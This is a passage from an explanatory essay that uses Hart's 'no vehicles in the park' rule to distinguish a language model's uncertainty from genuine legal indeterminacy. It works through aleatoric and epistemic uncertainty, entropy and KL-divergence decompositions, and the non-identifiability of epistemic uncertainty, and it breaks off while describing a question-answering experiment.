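# Telling a Model's Own Uncertainty from Real Indeterminacy in How a Rule Applies

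## What it is for a model to be unsure and for a rule to be unsettled

"No vehicles in the park" is an imaginary rule that legal philosophers use to study how a general rule applies to a particular case. The Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced it in a 1958 article, and the American legal theorist Lon Fuller replied in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Hart almost certainly got the idea from *McBoyle v. United States*, a 1931 case about whether an airplane was a vehicle under a stolen-vehicle statute.

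The rule also suits a newer problem. A language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict which words come next, can take a written rule and a report of an event and answer whether the event broke the rule. Sometimes its answer wavers. The model may lack a fact or part of the rule, or it may handle the wording badly. Or the rule may leave the case open, so that well-informed people would disagree about it too. These causes can look the same from the outside.

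### A van and three scooters

An interpreter is any person or program that applies the rule. It has to return a verdict, which here is either "violation" or "no violation". A delivery van standing on the lawn is a clear case, meaning that competent interpreters who have all the facts and the whole rule give the same verdict on it.

The scooter gives more trouble, and it comes in three versions.

Suppose a warden's report reads "scooter ridden across the lawn at noon", with no mention of a motor. "Scooter" can mean a child's push-along board or a petrol machine with a number plate. Suppose too that every competent interpreter would let the child pass and fine the rider of the petrol machine. Then the only obstacle to a verdict is a fact missing from the report, and that fact is about the case, not the rule.

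Now suppose the report is complete, and the scooter has an electric motor and does 25 kilometres an hour. A few pages after the ban, the park's by-laws define "vehicle" as any conveyance with a motor, but whoever set up the model pasted in only the one-line ban. Anyone with the by-laws could tell at once that the scooter is banned. For the model, the definition is an unknown rule, meaning existing rule text, a definition or a precedent that the interpreter lacks or has forgotten. The term covers forgetting because a model may have been trained on the by-laws and still fail to reproduce them when the case comes up.

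In the last version, the scooter has a small electric motor and goes no faster than a brisk walk. The report gives all the relevant facts, the by-laws contain no definition, and no earlier ruling exists. Some competent readers call the scooter a vehicle because it carries a person under its own power. Others say it isn't one because, for everybody else in the park, it is no different from the child's push-along board. Each side relies on a reading, which is a defensible way of understanding the rule's words that yields a verdict on the case. Here, contested meaning is doubt between readings that remains once the facts and the rule's materials are known, so the slow scooter is a contested case. The rule itself is then in a state of interpretive indeterminacy, meaning that all its text and all the facts together don't settle the matter.

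Under these definitions, the scooter with the missing fact and the scooter with the unknown definition are both *clear* cases, because interpreters who had the fact and the definition would agree. An interpreter who isn't fully informed can therefore have very good reason to be unsure about a clear case.

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, a paper on why some computer-based work resists automation, uses a similar division from the organisational theorist Karl Weick. In 1979 Weick separated uncertainty, where information is missing, from equivocality, where people hold conflicting interpretations of the same information. According to Li, more data helps with uncertainty but not with equivocality. Weick's uncertainty includes both the missing fact and the unknown rule, because in both cases the information can be obtained. It still seems worth separating them, because a second interview with the warden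 doesn't help a model that lacks the by-laws. Li also makes the much stronger claim that AI cannot help at all where interpretations conflict. Li argues for this from social theory without testing it, and the scooter example does not depend on it.

### Core and penumbra

*The Concept of Law* (Hart, 1961) gave the contrast between clear and contested cases its best-known form. Hart held that every rule has "a core of certainty and a penumbra of doubt". The core of the park rule contains the motor-car, the bus and the motor-cycle, familiar things that people already agree are vehicles. The penumbra contains things that share some features with the plain cases and lack others, such as bicycles, airplanes and roller skates, so there are reasons both for and against calling them vehicles. Rules for interpreting rules can shrink the penumbra but cannot abolish it, because they also use general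 words that need interpreting. Hart called this feature of language "open texture" and gave a further reason why careful drafting cannot remove it. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want in the combinations they did not foresee. The people who made the park rule, for example, chose peace and quiet over motor-cars and buses, but they never weighed peace and quiet against the pleasure children take in electric toy cars, so whoever decides whether the rule covers such a toy is, in effect, making a choice.

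Hart was concerned with the lawmaker's ignorance of the future. In the scooter report, the interpreter instead lacks a fact about the case at hand, which can happen even if whoever wrote the rule foresaw everything.

Fuller (1958) did not accept the core. In his reply, *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, he asks about a group of patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but whether the rule keeps it out is far from clear. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply a rule from the meaning of its words alone, without some idea of its purpose. Schauer points out that Fuller would have had little quarrel with the penumbra.

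The definition of a clear case given above applies whoever is right in this argument, because it depends only on whether competent interpreters agree, whatever the source of their agreement. By that test the truck may well be a contested case even though nobody doubts that trucks are vehicles. Fuller's account of why easy cases are easy also helps with the van and the scooter. He observed that a noisy automobile has to stay out whether the rule is there to keep the park quiet or to protect people walking there from injury, and the van is excluded for both reasons. The slow electric scooter makes almost no noise but could still knock somebody over, so a reader who thinks the rule is about quiet will probably allow it, while a reader who thinks it is about injuries may not.

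### How unsure a model is, as a number

For a language model, "unsure" can describe a probability distribution rather than a state of mind. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Somebody who wants a one-word verdict can read off the probabilities of the permitted answers and rescale them to add up to one, or ask the same question many times and count the answers. Either method produces a predictive distribution, the probabilities the model assigns to the possible verdicts on one case. The more spread out this distribution is, the more unsure the model is about the case.

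Entropy puts a number on the spread. For possible verdicts with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The quantity −ln p is a measure of surprise: it is zero for an outcome that was certain and grows without limit as the outcome becomes less likely. Entropy is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its own probability. For a model that gives 95% to "violation" and 5% to "no violation", the likely verdict contributes 0.95 × 0.051, or 0.049, and the unlikely one contributes 0.05 × 2.996, or 0.150. The total is 0.199.

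| Probabilities of the two verdicts | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 100/0 | 0 |
| 95/5 | 0.199 |
| 75/25 | 0.562 |
| 50/50 | 0.693 |

Entropy over two verdicts is highest at an even split, where it equals ln 2, or 0.693. It does not fall linearly as the model becomes more certain. A model at 75/25 would give the same verdict every time in a forced choice, but its entropy is still 81% of the maximum, so most of the drop comes between 75/25 and certainty.

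Entropy also does not depend on which verdict the model favors. A model that gives 95% to "no violation" for the van on the lawn is wrong, but its entropy is 0.199, the same as that of a model that gives 95% to "violation".

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers in machine learning have long divided uncertainty by its source. The usual reference is Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice) is uncertainty ascribed to the thing predicted, which more training data would not remove. Their standard example is the toss of a coin, where even the best possible model can only give probabilities for heads and tails. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty ascribed to the predictor's lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model could remove. Here they ask whether the Swahili word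 *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone with no Swahili may be exactly as unsure about that as about the coin, and the possible answers are even the same, but a dictionary ends the doubt. (It means "head".)

A bent coin can show both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. After three tosses, an observer has little idea of the coin's bias, and that ignorance is epistemic. After ten thousand tosses, the observer knows that it lands heads about 60% of the time but still cannot be sure how the next toss will land. The remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classifiers, states the limiting case, in which a predictor that knew the true probabilities exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty left, even if several outcomes were still possible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with a weather forecaster, who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or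 can put it at 20% and be quite uncertain of that figure because she has too little data.

The epistemic part of a learning system's uncertainty has two sources. The designers may have chosen a kind of model that cannot represent the true relation between inputs and outcomes, however much data it gets. Or the kind of model may be suitable, but the training data are too few or too poor to pick out the best version of it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call these model uncertainty and approximation uncertainty. The aleatoric part would remain even with the best model and unlimited data, because the same input can occur with different outcomes.

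The definitions have hardly changed since. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) repeats them with the small qualification that aleatoric uncertainty is what modellers treat as irreducible within their chosen framework. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, applies them to language models. No additional context or training will let a model predict a fair coin flip with more than 50% accuracy, but more informative training examples or worked examples in the prompt can make up for missing knowledge. The definitions have critics, including Young (2026) in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, but most of the field uses them.

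Whether the division matters depends on what the predictor is allowed to do. If it has to answer yes or no immediately, the source of its uncertainty may be irrelevant, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesian statisticians often argue this. The source matters when the predictor can decline to answer or put the decision off while it collects more information. An interpreter of park rules can usually do both, and it can collect information by asking the warden about the motor or sending for the by-laws.

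### Clear or contested, confident or unsure

Whether a case is clear or contested depends on the rule, its materials and the people competent to read them, while a model's confidence depends on the model and its input. Neither determines the other, so there are four combinations. In the table, 95/5 counts as confident and 50/50 as unsure, and the model has all the facts and the whole rule in both rows.

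| | Confident model | Unsure model |
|---|---|---|
| Clear case | Van on the lawn: 95% violation | Van on the lawn: 50% violation |
| Contested case | Slow motorised scooter: 95% violation | Slow motorised scooter: 50% violation |

The table is a simplification, since both properties come in degrees. If competent readers split nine to one on whether a rule covers a scooter, the case is less contested than if they split evenly. Any cutoff between a confident model and an unsure one, such as an entropy of 0.5, is a convention.

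The top-left and bottom-right cells seem unproblematic. The problems arise in the other two, where a model doubts a clear case or is confident about a contested one. Experiments on language models have found both.

When the model is at 50% on the van, its doubt may come from the report, which could be two pages long and mostly about flower beds, rather than from the rule. The scooter with the unknown definition can belong in this cell too. The model's doubt is reasonable there, given the information it has, but it doesn't show that the by-laws are vague, because they answer the question a few pages later.

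The slow scooter at 95% shows the opposite error. Competent readers disagree about whether it breaks the rule, but the model's output reflects almost none of that disagreement. If Hart was right that a decision in the penumbra is in effect a choice, then someone ought to make that choice knowingly. A bare verdict of "violation" looks the same as the verdict on the van, so a reader can't tell from it that there is a choice to make.

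An organisation that has a model apply its written policies will often send the unsure verdicts to a person and let the confident ones stand. Reviewers then receive clear cases that the model was unsure about, while its confident verdicts on contested cases settle, without human review, questions the policy left open.

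## Whether an unsettled rule counts as aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty is a reason to get more data or a better model, and aleatoric uncertainty is a reason to report the odds. It is hard to know which response suits the slow electric scooter, on which fully informed readers still disagree. Some writers treat such disagreement as aleatoric. Others hold that the rule has a right answer that nobody has established, which would make the uncertainty epistemic. A third view is that the rule itself leaves the matter open and that neither term describes this.

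### Aleatoric: a spread of verdicts to predict

Suppose a hundred competent readers look at the slow scooter and sixty of them answer "violation". A model predicting the next such reader's answer can do no better than give 60% to "violation", as with the bent coin. Polling another thousand readers would make the figure more precise, perhaps 58% or 61%, but would not move it towards 0 or 100.

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) takes this approach to "LLM judges", language models that stand in for human experts when there are too many items to label by hand. Experts may read the same item differently, so the judge should predict a distribution of labels rather than a single one. In this account, the spread of the experts' labels is aleatoric, a property of the item that more labelling can't remove. The judge may also not know how the experts split, and that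 ignorance is epistemic. A model that gives 95% to "violation" for the slow scooter therefore lacks knowledge about the readers, while one that gives 60% has nothing left to learn about them but is still unsure how the next one will answer.

This makes an unsettled rule measurable, but a raw tally of verdicts reflects other things too. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) also treats disagreement between annotators, the people who label data, as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty, because even perfectly reliable and confident annotators can differ. It classes an annotator's own hesitation as measurement noise and lists unclear guidelines among the causes of hesitation. An unsettled rule is a very unclear guideline, so hesitation over it would count as noise. If sixty readers are sure that the scooter is a vehicle and forty are sure that it isn't, this approach attributes the uncertainty to the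 scooter. If all hundred think it could go either way and each just picks an answer, the tally may look much the same, but the uncertainty now counts as noise in the readers.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) makes a different distinction, between what annotators believe the correct label is and how consistently they express that belief. A reader who believes the scooter is allowed but ticks the wrong box adds to the spread of labels without adding to the disagreement about whether the scooter is allowed.

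Missing facts can also widen the spread. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) examines why legal experts disagreed when annotating human-rights cases, and distinguishes rules that allow several interpretations from incomplete information and from personal opinion. The experts reported trouble with the article on fair trials, which has many sub-parts, because they often could not tell which part the applicant had complained about, and one more line in the file would have told them.

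Treating an unsettled rule as aleatoric uncertainty also changes the question from whether the rule was broken to how many readers would say it was. A lawyer advising a client on whether to sue may well want to know how a typical judge would vote. But the scooter rider wants to know whether he broke the rule, and learning that sixty readers in a hundred would say he did doesn't quite answer that.

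### Epistemic: a right answer that nobody has established

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that even a hard case has, in principle, a right answer that proper interpretation can discover. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) counts this among the most influential rebuttals of strong claims that law is indeterminate. If Dworkin was right, readers split sixty-forty because one group is mistaken, not because the rule is indeterminate, and the model's uncertainty is an ordinary lack of knowledge.

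The philosopher Timothy Williamson reached a similar view, called epistemicism, by thinking about words. Silk (2019), in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, explains it with an example from the legal theorist Timothy Endicott. A new tyre is not bald, and losing one molecule of rubber never seems to turn a tyre that isn't bald into one that is. Together, these statements imply that no tyre ever goes bald, so nobody can break a rule against driving on bald tyres. Epistemicists reject the statement about single molecules. They hold that a tyre becomes bald at an exact point, but that nobody can know where it is, because a word's meaning depends on how people use it and slight changes in use would shift the boundary. By the same reasoning, a motorised board would become a vehicle at an exact combination of speed, weight and power.

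Dworkin and Williamson both attribute the doubt to ignorance, but they disagree about whether it can be removed. A follower of Dworkin can hope that a better argument will settle whether the rule covers the scooter. Williamson holds that neither argument nor measurement will find the boundary of a vague word. If he is right, the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty is wrong to assume that all uncertainty due to ignorance can be reduced.

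Young proves that more data of the same kind can fail to reduce uncertainty that comes from ignorance, even where no vague word is involved. Suppose every training case is of type A, and the labels on type A are fair coin flips. A single hidden coin toss, made at the start, sets the label on every case of type B. The model has to predict the label of a type B case. The standard measure of epistemic uncertainty is how much the entropy of the prediction would fall if the model knew the hidden toss. Here it would fall from 0.693 to zero, so all the uncertainty counts as epistemic. But type A cases carry no information about the toss, so a million more of them would not reduce the uncertainty, while a single labelled type B case would remove it. Young concludes that more data of the same kind can remove one part of epistemic uncertainty, and only a different source of data can remove the other.

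The fast scooter, which is covered by a by-law definition the model has not seen, resembles this construction. Delivery vans are prohibited under any definition of "vehicle", so more verdicts on vans would teach the model nothing about where the by-laws draw the line, but reading the by-laws would settle the question. No text would settle it for the slow scooter.

A theory of vagueness doesn't determine whether an unsettled rule should be labeled aleatoric or epistemic. Endicott concluded that anyone who accepts Williamson's theory that vague words have exact boundaries must also accept that every rule has a right answer. Silk rejects that conclusion. The word "vehicle" could have an exact boundary while the law allows a judge to decide either way whenever nobody can locate it. Someone who thinks that words have no exact boundaries can also consistently hold that legal practice requires judges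 to proceed as if they did.

The epistemic answer also has a practical difficulty, because nobody has a record of the right answers. Past court decisions may not be a reliable substitute, since *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* warns that legal outcomes can depend on appeals, settlements and procedural decisions. The paper separates this data problem from the philosophical question of whether the law itself is indeterminate. A model trained on such outcomes learns how disputes ended, but we can't tell from the data whether it has also learned the right answers.

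### Neither: the rule leaves the matter open

Sichelman (2025), in *The Order of Physical Law*, a working paper that uses legal concepts to analyze quantum measurement, distinguishes two kinds of legal indeterminacy. It is epistemological when the law gives a definite result but observers lack the knowledge to see it, for example because the parties to a new lawsuit don't yet have the key facts. It is ontological when even complete knowledge of the relevant facts and law would not fix the parties' rights and obligations, because the indeterminacy lies in the law itself. His example is a patent suit in which expert observers agree that the courts have a 60% chance of finding the patent valid. Sichelman adds that legal formalists regard all legal indeterminacy as epistemological.

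Nanda, Marcos and Veiga, in *When AI Should Refuse to Decide* (2026), defend the ontological view, though in different words, for three treaties with overlapping obligations on the use of genetic material from the sea. In their example, a research group relies on an Indigenous community's traditional knowledge to collect samples, partly in a coastal state's waters and partly beyond any state's jurisdiction. One treaty, the Nagoya Protocol, requires sharing benefits with communities that hold such knowledge, but its territorial scope excludes knowledge about material from beyond national jurisdiction. A newer agreement covers those waters but doesn't settle how its benefit-sharing provisions relate to Nagoya's. Even if a model knew every line of all three treaties, how they apply to this case would still be open. They conclude that the indeterminacy is a structural property of the legal regime,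 and that calling it epistemic uncertainty wrongly suggests more information could resolve it.

This is a persuasive objection to the epistemic label, at least for anyone who doesn't share Dworkin's view. It is a much weaker objection to the aleatoric label, because by definition more data doesn't remove aleatoric uncertainty either, and the paper contrasts legal indeterminacy only with the epistemic kind. The paper's experiment tested how well four language models could find the relevant provisions, out of 377, for fifteen legal questions. The best model found 53% of the relevant provisions, and 77% of what it retrieved was relevant. A provision that the model failed to find is an unknown rule rather than an unsettled one, so the claim about structure rests on the legal analysis of the treaties, not on these scores.

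A better reason to reject the aleatoric label as well is that the list of possible outcomes may be incomplete. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds a third category to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt about whether an analysis uses adequate variables and categories. Like Sichelman, it calls this ontological uncertainty, but it means something different by the term. The probabilities of "violation" and "no violation" must add up to one, which leaves no probability for "the rule does not settle the case". If the rule does not settle the case, then 60/40 is a forecast about readers and describes the rule badly.

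One could add a third verdict, and Nanda and colleagues propose something similar, a separate form of output for contested law. But a warden looking at a scooter still has to decide whether to issue a fine, and a model that advises him will eventually have to choose between the same two options.

A 60/40 forecast looks the same whether a question has a settled answer the forecaster doesn't know or has no settled answer, so the probabilities don't help to choose between these views. Sichelman notes that ordinary probability theory can represent both situations equally well.

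### Where the labels strain

No random process produces the readers' verdicts, but that need not rule out the aleatoric label, since even a coin toss is arguably random only to someone who doesn't know enough physics. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the coin to argue that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is unambiguous only within a chosen model of analysis. An observer who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, so uncertainty that had been aleatoric would count as epistemic.

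With readers, the extra information is much easier to get, because a verdict on the slow scooter tends to follow from what the reader thinks the rule is for. A model that knew each reader's view of the purpose could predict most of the hundred verdicts one by one, and the 60/40 spread would largely vanish from its forecasts, but the rule would be as unsettled as before. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* warns that the aleatoric category mixes uncertainty that is irreducible relative to a chosen model with uncertainty that is irreducible in a fundamental sense. The spread of verdicts appears irreducible only as long as the model doesn't know who is reading. Similarly, in Sichelman's view, knowing a judge's habits might improve a forecast of the outcome, but legal indeterminacy concerns only what remains once the legally relevant facts and the applicable law are known.

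The spread also depends on who counts as a competent interpreter. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) measures disagreement as the entropy of a pool of interpreters' judgments. It suggests reducing this entropy without rewording the rule, by requiring all interpreters to follow one method, such as keeping to the text or following the rule's purpose. The paper also claims that narrowing the permitted methods can never increase the entropy, but that isn't true in general. For example, if eight of ten interpreters keep to the text and all answer "violation", while the other two go by purpose and disagree with each other, the pool splits nine to one. If all ten must go by purpose and the eight then divide as the two did, the pool splits evenly and the entropy rises. The entropy therefore depends on both the rule and the panel, which fits poorly with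 the idea that the spread is a property of the item.

A ruling is also hard to classify as aleatoric or epistemic. The park committee could vote on Tuesday that motorised boards count as vehicles, which would end the dispute over the slow scooter. The doubt can therefore be removed, but not by learning anything. Young's point that reducibility depends on the means available helps a little, because a ruling is one more means. But Young's hidden coin had already landed before anyone looked at it, whereas the committee's vote doesn't report an existing answer, unless Dworkin was right. Sichelman describes a court's judgment as the exercise of a power that makes an indeterminate legal relation definite. After the vote, the contested meaning becomes a settled rule that is missing from the training data of every model trained before Tuesday.

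The case of the missing fact shows most clearly that the classification depends on the modeller. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009), a paper on risk in engineering, calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory (aleatoric) if the modeller sees none. The warden's report mentions a scooter but doesn't say whether it has a motor. A program that receives the report through a web form and can't reply has to treat the motor as a matter of chance, perhaps using the share of scooters in that park that have one. For a chatbot that can write back and ask the warden, the same uncertainty is epistemic.

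*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 ICLR blog post, applies the engineers' argument to chatbots. A chatbot's uncertainty counts as epistemic while it can still ask questions, becomes aleatoric when it decides to stop asking, and becomes epistemic again if it comes up with another question. *JUCAL* similarly notes that, for classifiers, measuring an additional feature can reduce supposedly irreducible uncertainty. In the scooter report, that feature is the motor.

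### One word, several definitions

Machine learning researchers don't agree on what "aleatoric" and "epistemic" mean. The ICLR post lists nine schools of thought and shows that some contradict each other. Its example for epistemic uncertainty is a model that has narrowed its beliefs down to two possibilities. In the park case, this would be a model that is certain competent readers agree about some new device but can't tell whether all of them would say "violation" or none would.

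Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between the remaining hypotheses will say it is as high as it can be, because the two hypotheses give opposite predictions. Those who define it by the number of remaining hypotheses will say it is near zero, because only two of the many possible splits remain. Those who define it by distance from the training data would need to know how many similar devices the model had seen. According to the post, each definition is well grounded.

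The term "aleatoric" is also ambiguous. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds that it has covered several distinct quantities, including the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited training data, the spread in its training labels, and the spread in the labels used to test it. These can differ widely. If all the training verdicts came from one strict warden who bans anything with a wheel, a model with unlimited data would have zero uncertainty about the slow scooter. The hundred readers whose verdicts are used to test it would still split sixty to forty, an entropy of 0.673. Either zero or 0.673 could be called the aleatoric uncertainty of this case.

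The post and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* both conclude that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are too few for the quantities researchers care about. The post doesn't call for dropping the terms, but it says anyone who uses them should state which definition they mean and which task it serves. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes starting from the decision at hand and deriving the measure of uncertainty from the loss that a wrong decision would incur.

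### The labels side by side, and a test that does without them

The table applies four definitions to the three sources of doubt in the scooter example, and each heading states a definition as a question. The question about training data is the usual one in machine learning. The question about the modeller comes from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, the one about the source of data from Young, and the one about full facts and law from Sichelman. None of them wrote about scooters, so the entries are applications of their definitions. The column on the source of data treats the motor as one of the things the model is meant to learn.

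| Source of doubt | Would more training data remove it? | Does the modeller see a way to reduce it? | Which source of data would remove it? | Would full facts and law remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact (the motor) | Aleatoric: more reports that omit the motor don't help | Epistemic if one may ask the warden, aleatoric if not | Epistemic, but only the warden has the data | Epistemological |
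| Unknown rule (the by-laws) | Epistemic, if the data include the by-laws | Epistemic if one can get the by-laws, aleatoric if not | Epistemic, but only the by-laws have the data | Epistemological |
| Contested meaning (the slow scooter) | Aleatoric if the target is the spread of verdicts, epistemic if there is a right answer | Aleatoric, unless the modeller shares Dworkin's view | None: a ruling ends the doubt but is not data about an existing answer | Ontological, or epistemological if Dworkin was right |

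Most of the conditions in the bottom row concern whether the rule has a right answer, which legal philosophers have debated for decades. Sichelman's distinction suggests a question that people classifying a model's uncertainty can ask without settling that debate, which is whether interpreters still disagree when they have all the facts and rule materials.

A researcher would give ten competent interpreters the case as the model received it and count their verdicts, then count again after supplying the missing facts, and a third time after supplying every definition and earlier ruling. If the case doesn't mention whether the scooter has a motor, the interpreters may split five to five, then all agree once they learn that it runs on petrol. For the fast scooter, they agree after reading the by-laws. If they still divide six to four over the slow scooter, it is a contested case. Dworkin could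 say that some of them are mistaken, and Hart that the rule does not settle the case, but both would accept the count.

Courts run a rough version of this test whenever several judges hear one case. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024) studies judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, whose judges sometimes divide even with the facts, the legal arguments and both sides' evidence in front of them. It attributes part of the division to genuine ambiguity in the law, which the drafters of the human-rights convention partly intended, since flexible wording lets the court take account of conditions in different countries. It also notes that the evidence can be limited or contradictory. A split vote may therefore mean that the judges lacked a fact nobody could supply, in which case the vote is not a valid test.

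The same caution applies to the ten interpreters. If the researcher doesn't know that the by-laws exist, the panel will still disagree about the fast scooter after receiving everything the researcher has, and the researcher will record a clear case as contested. The opposite error is also possible, since ten interpreters who all trained under the same strict warden may agree at once about the slow scooter, and nobody will notice that the case is open to dispute.

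## Why one probability cannot separate the two

An organisation that runs a model over thousands of reports doesn't have time to put each one to ten informed readers. The model's own probabilities are much easier to get, but when a model gives 50% to "violation", it may be handling the rule badly, or informed readers may be evenly split over the case. No calculation on the probabilities can show which, and a little arithmetic shows why.

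### Splitting the surprise into two parts

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) uses two distributions over the same list of possible answers. The model's predictive distribution is p, and the true distribution, p*, gives the actual probability of each answer. When the question is how a rule applies, p* has to be defined by people's judgments. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) does this for labelling tasks, defining p* as the distribution that infinitely many competent annotators would produce. In the park example, p* is the share of competent, fully informed readers who give each verdict. It is 100/0 for the van on the lawn and split between verdicts for the slow scooter.

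The total uncertainty is the cross-entropy between the two distributions:

CE(p*, p) = −(p*₁ ln p₁ + p*₂ ln p₂ + …)

Like entropy, this is an average surprise. The model's probabilities fix how surprising each verdict is, and the true shares fix how often each verdict turns up. Cross-entropy therefore measures how surprised somebody who relied on the model would be, on average, by the readers' verdicts. It always splits exactly into two parts:

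CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

H(p*) is the entropy of the true distribution. It is the surprise that remains even for a model whose probabilities match the readers perfectly, and Tomov and colleagues call it the aleatoric part. The other part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from p*:

KL(p* ‖ p) = p*₁ ln(p*₁/p₁) + p*₂ ln(p*₂/p₂) + …

This is the extra surprise from relying on p instead of p*. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it has no upper limit, because a model can give almost no probability to a verdict that many readers reach. Tomov and colleagues call it the epistemic part, assuming that the model is flexible enough to represent p*, so a better version of the model could reduce it to zero.

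If we treat the readers' verdicts as the truth, uncertainty from contested meaning is aleatoric by definition. Doubt that comes from a missing fact or an unknown rule counts as epistemic, because fully informed readers don't share it.

### Four park cases

Suppose informed readers split evenly over whether the slow scooter violates the rule. One model gives a 50% probability of violation for both the van and the scooter, and another gives 95% for both.

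Every reader's verdict on the van is "violation". The model gave that verdict a probability of one half, so the surprise is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. The readers' entropy is zero, so the whole 0.693 is epistemic. For the scooter, readers give each of the two verdicts half the time. Each verdict has a surprise of 0.693, so the average is again 0.693. But the readers' entropy is also 0.693, so the epistemic part is zero.

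The model at 95/5 does well on the van, where its surprise is −ln 0.95, or 0.051. On the scooter, half the readers return the verdict it gave 95%, for a surprise of 0.051, and half return the other, for a surprise of 2.996. The average is 1.523, which is 0.830 above the readers' entropy of 0.693.

| Model's p | Case | Total | Aleatoric, H(p*) | Epistemic, KL(p* ‖ p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | Van (clear) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
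| 50/50 | Slow scooter (evenly contested) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 95/5 | Van (clear) | 0.051 | 0 | 0.051 |
| 95/5 | Slow scooter (evenly contested) | 1.523 | 0.693 | 0.830 |

When the model predicts 50/50 for both the van and the scooter, its total uncertainty is the same for both, but a better model could remove all of the uncertainty about the van and none about the scooter. When it predicts 95/5 for both, its entropy is 0.199 in each case, but its epistemic uncertainty is about sixteen times as large for the scooter as for the van.

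### Why no formula applied to p can help

Filling in that table required knowing what the readers think, but the model's user sees only the p column. Tomov and colleagues prove a proposition about this situation, which they call the non-identifiability of epistemic uncertainty. For any prediction over K possible answers, there is one possible truth under which the model's epistemic uncertainty is zero and another under which it is at least ln K, which is about 0.693 for two verdicts. Any formula that turns a prediction into a number gives the same result under both.

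Any prediction can have zero or high epistemic uncertainty, depending on how readers answer. If the readers split exactly as the model predicts, the divergence is zero. If they all choose the verdict to which the model gives the lowest probability, the divergence equals that verdict's surprise. This is at least ln K, because the lowest of K probabilities that sum to 1 can't exceed 1/K. For example, a prediction of 95% "violation" and 5% "no violation" has zero epistemic uncertainty if 95 of 100 readers answer "violation", and 2.996 if all 100 answer "no violation". The formula's input is 95/5 in both cases, so its output is the same.

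The proposition applies to entropy, the highest probability and the gap between the two leading answers. It also applies to asking the same question a thousand times and counting the answers, since the counts only estimate p. It doesn't apply to information beyond p, such as the by-laws or another person's verdict. It also doesn't apply to a model's internal activations, which determine p but can't be reconstructed from it.

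It is also a worst-case result. It shows that both explanations of a 50/50 prediction are possible, but not that they are equally likely. A warden with good reason to think that nearly every report in the pile is a clear case can reasonably take such a prediction as a sign of the model's own uncertainty.

Tomov and colleagues argue in an appendix that the trouble comes from not knowing how much ambiguity there is, rather than from ambiguity itself. If every report in the pile were known to be evenly contested, the epistemic part could be calculated from p alone. For two verdicts it would be −ln 2 − ½(ln p₁ + ln p₂), which gives the same 0.830 for a 95/5 prediction. In that pile, the more confident a prediction was, the more wrong it would be, which reverses the usual meaning of entropy.

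### When entropy does track error

According to many published tests, entropy and similar measures are good at spotting a model's errors. The proposition doesn't contradict these tests, because most used questions with a single correct answer. For such questions, H(p*) is zero, and the epistemic part reduces to −ln of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Tomov and colleagues derive two bounds for this case.

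When one of two verdicts is correct, a high-entropy prediction always has some epistemic uncertainty. If the prediction's entropy is at least 0.562 nats, it gives neither verdict more than 75%. The correct verdict therefore gets at most 75%, so the model's epistemic uncertainty is at least −ln 0.75, or 0.288 nats.

A low average loss limits how often a model can be confidently wrong, but it can't rule out a mistake in any single prediction. If the entropy is at most 0.199, the model gives one verdict a probability of at least 95%. The epistemic uncertainty is then at most 0.051 if that verdict is correct and at least 2.996 if it is wrong. Suppose the average loss over all cases is 0.15 and the model is confident on 80% of them. Each confident mistake adds at least about 3 to the total loss, so at most 5% of all cases can be confident mistakes. That is about 6% of the confident predictions,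 so at least about 94% of them are correct.

Both bounds fail for contested cases. The correct prediction for an evenly contested case has high entropy but no epistemic uncertainty, and a good model no longer has a reason to be confident on most cases.

### Questions with several right answers

To see how much this matters in practice, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with several correct answers and a known p*. They reworded each question in two existing collections, MAQA and AmbigQA, to ask for a single answer, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" They estimated p* by counting how often English Wikipedia states each answer. They searched about 65 million short passages for ones containing both the answer and a keyword from the question, then had a language model check that each passage stated the fact. For the fire triangle they counted 31 passages for heat,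 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, or 35%, 36% and 29%. They dropped questions for which some answer never turned up, keeping 468 from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

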